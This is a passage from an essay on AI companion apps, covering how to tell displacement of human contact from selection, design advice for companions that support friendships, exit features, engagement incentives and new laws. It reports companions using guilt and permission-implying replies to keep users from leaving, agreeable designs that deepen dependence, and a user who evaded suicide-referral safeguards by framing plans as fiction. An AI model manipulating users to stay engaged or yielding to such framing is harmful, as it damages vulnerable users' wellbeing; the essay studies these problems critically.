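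A companion can also displace professional help. Some participants used one to keep up with treatment or cope between therapy sessions, while others gradually felt less need for therapy. The study cites earlier work in which people replaced their therapist with a companion or lost the motivation to find a therapist. Losing an hour of therapy a week could matter a great deal to someone who is ill, even though it would barely change a measure of their social contact.

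### Separating displacement from selection

If lonely people choose companions, heavy users will have less human contact even if the companion has no effect on it. Researchers call this selection. To separate it from displacement, they would need to measure both contact and use repeatedly, and fit two equations:

later contact = *a* × earlier contact + *b* × earlier use

later use = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier contact

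Displacement predicts a negative *b*, meaning that of two people who began with equal contact, the one who uses the companion more will later see people less. Selection predicts a negative *d*, meaning that people with little contact later use the companion more. Both could be negative, in which case isolated people take up companions and then become more isolated. The surveys should be weeks apart, because many other things can change over a year. Even then, a developing depression could increase use first and reduce contact afterwards, which would look like displacement.

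Researchers could test this by recruiting heavy users and randomly asking half of them to stop for two months. Among those who stopped, contact with people should recover if the companion had been replacing it, and stay about the same if they had few people to see in the first place. Finding no change would be inconclusive, however, because neglected friendships may take longer than two months to revive. Researchers would also have to watch closely for distress in people as attached as Mike was. The closure of an app like Soulmate offers a cruder version of this test, with users of a surviving app for comparison.

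The timing of recruitment also matters, because any human contact participants lost early on was already gone when the research began. Zhang et al. and Maples et al. both required participants to have used the app for over a month, and about half of Zhang's original sample had used Character.AI for more than a year.

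## Designing a companion that supports human relationships

Developers have to decide how a companion behaves long before they can have a year of data on its users' friendships. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) credit Malfacini with design principles for supporting human relationships and with the argument that a companion's effect on human flourishing depends largely on whether it complements human contact or substitutes for it. According to the machine-written summary of her article, her advice covers how human-like the companion is, how it reacts to rudeness and kindness, when it suggests contacting a friend, what it shows about time spent, and how a user can leave.

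Knox and colleagues give much the same advice but reach it differently, by listing traits that could make a companion harmful, such as possessiveness, and asking how a better design would avoid each one. They rightly call their recommendations preliminary. Researchers have tested a few of them, mostly in systems other than companion apps, but nobody seems to have tested them all together.

### How human-like to make it

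A companion that talks like a person should give better practice for talking to people. Someone rehearsing how to ask a flatmate for overdue rent learns more from a companion that makes excuses than from one that agrees at once. But users may also enjoy a realistic companion enough to keep it, and it could make it easier for them to do without people. This is the first conflict in Malfacini's advice.

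Evidence on attachment is easier to find than evidence on practice. The relationship-seeking chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested increased people's desire for AI companionship, but participants weren't using them to rehearse anything. *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance* (2026) found that some styles of AI character produced stronger feelings of intimacy and passion. Participants still distinguished AI characters from real people when judging trust and commitment. The encounters were brief, so they provide little evidence about what happens after months of conversation.

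*Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* (2026) reports that people who saw AI tools as more human-like tended to like them more, feel more supported by them and have a stronger need to belong. Human-like design might produce that need, or people who already want company might be more likely to see a chatbot as human-like. A developer would need to know which is true before basing a design on the finding.

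One way to ease the conflict is to let the companion behave like a person without claiming to be one. OpenAI's head of model behaviour and policy took roughly this position in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* in June 2025, writing that ChatGPT's default personality should be "warm, thoughtful, and helpful without seeking to form emotional bonds". The statement allows small talk, such as answering "I'm doing well", but rules out a fictional backstory, romantic interests and a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence. Since OpenAI employs Malfacini, this is not independent support for her view.

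Knox and colleagues also advise against a companion that expresses fear or suffering, unless the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. Practice at comforting someone is a plausible exception, because the user needs somebody to comfort. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, propose limiting human-like behaviour to role-play. The companion in their prototype is a cartoon cloud. When a user is nervous about approaching a classmate at lunch, the cloud offers to play the classmate. A label and an exit button stay on the screen during the role-play, and afterwards the cloud asks what the user learned. They have not yet evaluated the prototype with users.

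Users might still grow attached to the classmate. They might also grow attached to the cloud, because much of a companion's appeal comes from qualities no friend can offer. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues studied valued constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance. A trial of whether a less human-like design helps would have to measure both how well users handle a conversation with a stranger and how much time they spend with people, because a bad design could look good on either measure alone.

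### Reacting to rudeness and kindness

A companion could respond warmly when a user is considerate and more coolly when the user insults it, to preserve the ordinary consequences of treating someone well or badly. Knox and colleagues suggest temporary timeouts after hostile exchanges and gentle disagreement in place of constant approval. They distinguish flattery from what they call unconditional amiability, in which a companion may correct the user's facts but stays friendly however the user behaves, so removing flattery would not solve that problem.

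The best support for this advice is indirect and comes from the unresponsive simulated patients in the trial by Louie and colleagues. However, a counsellor who wants to improve may accept correction more readily than someone relaxing with Replika.

Timeouts could easily go wrong. A man who swears at his companion an hour after losing his job may need to keep talking, and a timeout would cut him off. Other users would learn which words trigger a timeout and express the same contempt politely. If the companion acts hurt, the user may start looking after its feelings, so it should probably end the exchange without claiming to be hurt.

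Researchers could test the feature with the email task that Bernays and colleagues used, and have raters score the replies for hostility without knowing which companion each participant had used. A fall in the number of insults would not show that the feature works, because users may only have learned to avoid the filter.

### Suggesting a friend

Knox and colleagues want a companion to encourage time with friends and to react well when the user leaves to see them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further with a prototype that prompts the user to contact a friend they haven't spoken to in a while, then opens a box for writing the message. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companions could join conversations between partners, relatives or friends, so that users are no longer alone with them. In its statement, OpenAI also worries that people may withdraw from "messy, demanding human connections",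 but it promises research and announces no feature of this kind.

The timing of a suggestion to contact other people matters. A user who has just said that nobody likes her may hear "why not call someone?" as a dismissal. Some users also have no safe person to call. In the Reddit posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed, people described exploring their gender identity, sexuality or mental health with a companion because it felt unsafe to do so with anyone they knew. A companion that kept sending them back to their families could harm them.

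Developers might be tempted to count how many suggestions the companion makes, or how many users tap on them. A better test would randomly decide each evening whether a user gets a suggestion, and then ask about the next day:

effect = share of days with contact after a suggestion − share of days with contact after no suggestion

If users saw or rang a friend on 30% of days after a suggestion and 26% of days without one, the effect would be 4 percentage points. This figure could mislead, because a suggestion on Tuesday might bring forward a call that the user would have made on Thursday. The trial would therefore also need a group that never received suggestions, to show whether total contact rose. Researchers should also ask users how the contact went, because otherwise unpleasant meetings would count as successes.

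### Showing time spent

A weekly total of time spent with a companion could help a user notice that twenty minutes a day has become two hours. Knox and colleagues distinguish what a person wants now from what they would like to want, as with a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. A companion that is available at midnight meets the first kind of want, and a record of how often the user talks to it that late might support the second.

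In the closest trial they cite, Hunt and colleagues found in 2018 that limiting social media use to 30 minutes a day for three weeks reduced loneliness and depression. But those participants had a limit to follow, and a total displayed on a screen is much easier to ignore. Users might also feel ashamed of the total without changing their behavior, or switch to a rival app that doesn't show one. A firm could even present the total as an achievement to keep up.

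Time spent in one app is therefore a poor measure of success. Researchers would have to track time on all chatbots and time with people, and compare users who see the total with randomly chosen users who don't. If companion use fell by an hour a week and television rose by an hour, the display would have reduced companion use without helping users' friendships.

### Letting the user leave

Some companions currently make it harder for users to leave a conversation. The marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and two colleagues studied what happens when users say goodbye. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye, depending on the data set, and that on some apps more than half did after long conversations. Knox and colleagues report that the replies commonly included appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something,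 and language implying that the user needed permission to go. The obvious first step is to remove such replies.

A sunset feature helps a user end or phase out the relationship with a companion. Knox and colleagues suggest a companion that becomes more independent over time, or whose story ends. Their precedent is the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet that in some versions found a partner and moved away after its owner had raised it well. In the prototype by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the companion brings up ending the relationship after the user has managed something difficult, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, and then reviews what the user has learned.

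Their advice draws on about 800 Reddit posts about endings. People who had decided to leave usually wrote as though the relationship was over, even when leaving hurt. Those who blamed a company's update for changing their companion often kept trying to restore it. "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain," one wrote. This difference is only weak evidence for giving users control over the ending, because people who chose to leave may have been readier to do so. Posts written at one moment also don't show who later went back.

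The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* often resumed an AI relationship after it ended, and some compared it to a drug they could not quit. Counting deleted accounts would therefore exaggerate a sunset feature's success. Developers could instead randomly offer either the feature or ordinary deletion to users who ask to leave. After one month and again after three, they could check whether those users are using any companion, how distressed they are, and whom they see.

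Companies also need to plan for the endings they impose. Knox and colleagues recommend publishing a shutdown plan at launch, while Poonsiriwong and colleagues want companies to phase in model changes and let users export their conversations. But exports also let users keep trying to bring back a lost companion. The user who described a cycle of pain was doing this by feeding saved conversations into new versions of the companion.

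### One complaint, two designs

In an invented example, Nadia complains to her companion every evening about her friend Ruth, who keeps cancelling their plans.

An agreeable companion tells Nadia that she deserves better and asks what else Ruth has done. Nadia feels understood and finds more to say. Over a month, her sessions grow from 20 minutes to 45. She stops answering Ruth's messages, and they go from two conversations a week to none. Nadia rates the companion highly throughout.

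An outward-looking companion also begins by listening. On the third evening, it mentions that Nadia has brought up Ruth every night and asks whether Ruth knows how Nadia feels. It offers to play Ruth so that Nadia can try out a message. As Ruth, it makes an excuse she might make, and then it suggests that Nadia send the message. The next day it asks how that went. Sessions fall to 10 minutes, and on some evenings Nadia doesn't open the app. She learns that Ruth has been caring for her father, and they start talking three times a week.

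The second result depends on Ruth being a decent friend. If Ruth had been mocking Nadia for years, Nadia might be better off seeing less of her, and a companion rewarded for every conversation between them would be giving bad advice. The companion should ask what Nadia wants from the friendship before steering her back to it. A trial should likewise record both how much contact Nadia had with other people and whether she was glad of it.

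### Who pays for shorter sessions

A firm that judged the two designs by session time would choose the agreeable one. This is the second conflict in Malfacini's advice, since a firm that earns money from engagement loses by sending users away. How much it loses depends on how it charges. For a flat subscription,

profit per user = monthly price × months subscribed − cost per hour × hours used

Suppose, for illustration, that a companion app charges $10 a month and each hour of conversation costs the firm $0.20. A user who talks for 30 hours a month and stays a year earns the firm $48 after computing costs. One who talks for 10 hours a month over the same period earns it $96. But if that lighter user makes friends and cancels after four months, the firm earns only $32. It can therefore afford to have users talk less more easily than it can afford to have them make friends and leave. If it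 relied on advertising or charged per message, it might earn less in both cases.

In practice, the two are hard to separate. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, more intensive use at the start was associated with roughly double the odds of still using chatbots a year later (an odds ratio of 1.95). Using them mainly for companionship, or confiding in them more, did not significantly predict continued use. The survey can't show that intensive use keeps people subscribed, but a firm that saw this pattern would have reason to keep use intensive. Zhang and colleagues argue against making engagement the main design goal, because time spent can signal commercial success while hiding a loss of human contact.

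Short product tests would influence design in the same direction. The warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues lost most of their extra appeal within a month, so a company that compared designs over a few days would pick the warmer one without seeing its appeal fade.

How much these incentives harm users is uncertain. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026), a research review, separates risks that researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance in some heavy users, from those they infer from how companies make money. It treats the inferred risks as hypotheses to test. De Freitas's farewell study makes the risk from these incentives more credible, although it doesn't show that the replies caused anyone to lose a friend.

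Some customers might pay for a companion that encourages its user to spend time with other people. A commenter on *Companions aren't coaches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines parents eagerly subscribing to one that helps their child make friends. That seems plausible for children, because their parents would be paying. An adult buying for himself at a lonely moment may prefer a more agreeable companion. This is partly why Knox and colleagues consider how a company sets its performance targets, and possible limits on practices that maximise engagement, as well as individual features.

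Users may object to being steered. One reader responded to OpenAI's statement by saying that adults in AI relationships understand what they are doing and that the company should trust them. This objection has some force against a companion that nags or decides for itself when a relationship should end, but less against a display of total time spent or an easy way to leave, since these let the user decide.

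### What the new laws ask for

UT Austin's *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that California and New York both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's law, SB 243, requires periodic notices that the chatbot is artificial, according to Knox and colleagues. It also requires companies to have protocols against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Neither provision requires companies to check whether their users are losing touch with other people.

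The notices most directly address human-likeness. Psychiatric Times (2026) likewise recommends that chatbots regularly remind users they aren't human. This could help users who are confused, but many attached users aren't. The users Manoli and colleagues interviewed became deeply attached while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities, so a notice would tell them what they already believed. OpenAI objects in its statement that such reminders become tiresome, at least when a user has only asked ChatGPT how it is. A trial could settle some of this by varying how often the notice appears and measuring users' attachment, their contact with people, and whether they remember that they are talking to software.

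Self-harm protocols address a more urgent danger, and they too can fail. Knox and colleagues describe a user who got around a chatbot's referrals to suicide prevention services by presenting his plans as a story. They add that it isn't yet clear how effective a safeguard must be to satisfy the California law.

Lawsuits and bad publicity have already changed some products. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat. This protects young users from further harm but also ends their existing relationships with chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found several users describing the ban as "absolute hell". The researchers support such protections, and want companies to plan how these relationships end as carefully as they plan the restriction.

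### How researchers have used the article

Later papers mostly cite Malfacini for possibilities worth testing. *Intimate Strangers by Design* cites her on how an always attentive companion could change what users want from people, as do Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues did not measure what users want from people, so their results neither support nor weaken the claim.

Knox and colleagues cite the article for the argument about complements and substitutes, and again for its point that companions affect people differently and its call for research on how effects vary with culture, sex, age and other factors. A single set of design rules fits badly with such differences. For example, a suggestion to ring a friend might help a shy student with several friends nearby but hurt a teenager whose family has rejected him.

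None of these papers disputes Malfacini's article where they cite it. Knox and colleagues separately mention the most basic challenge, from writers including Robert Sparrow, Joanna Bryson and Sherry Turkle, who question whether anyone should build AI companions at all. If they are right, advice on building a better companion wrongly assumes that one should be built. Malfacini's advice would still matter to the millions of people who already have a companion, especially the part about how to leave it.
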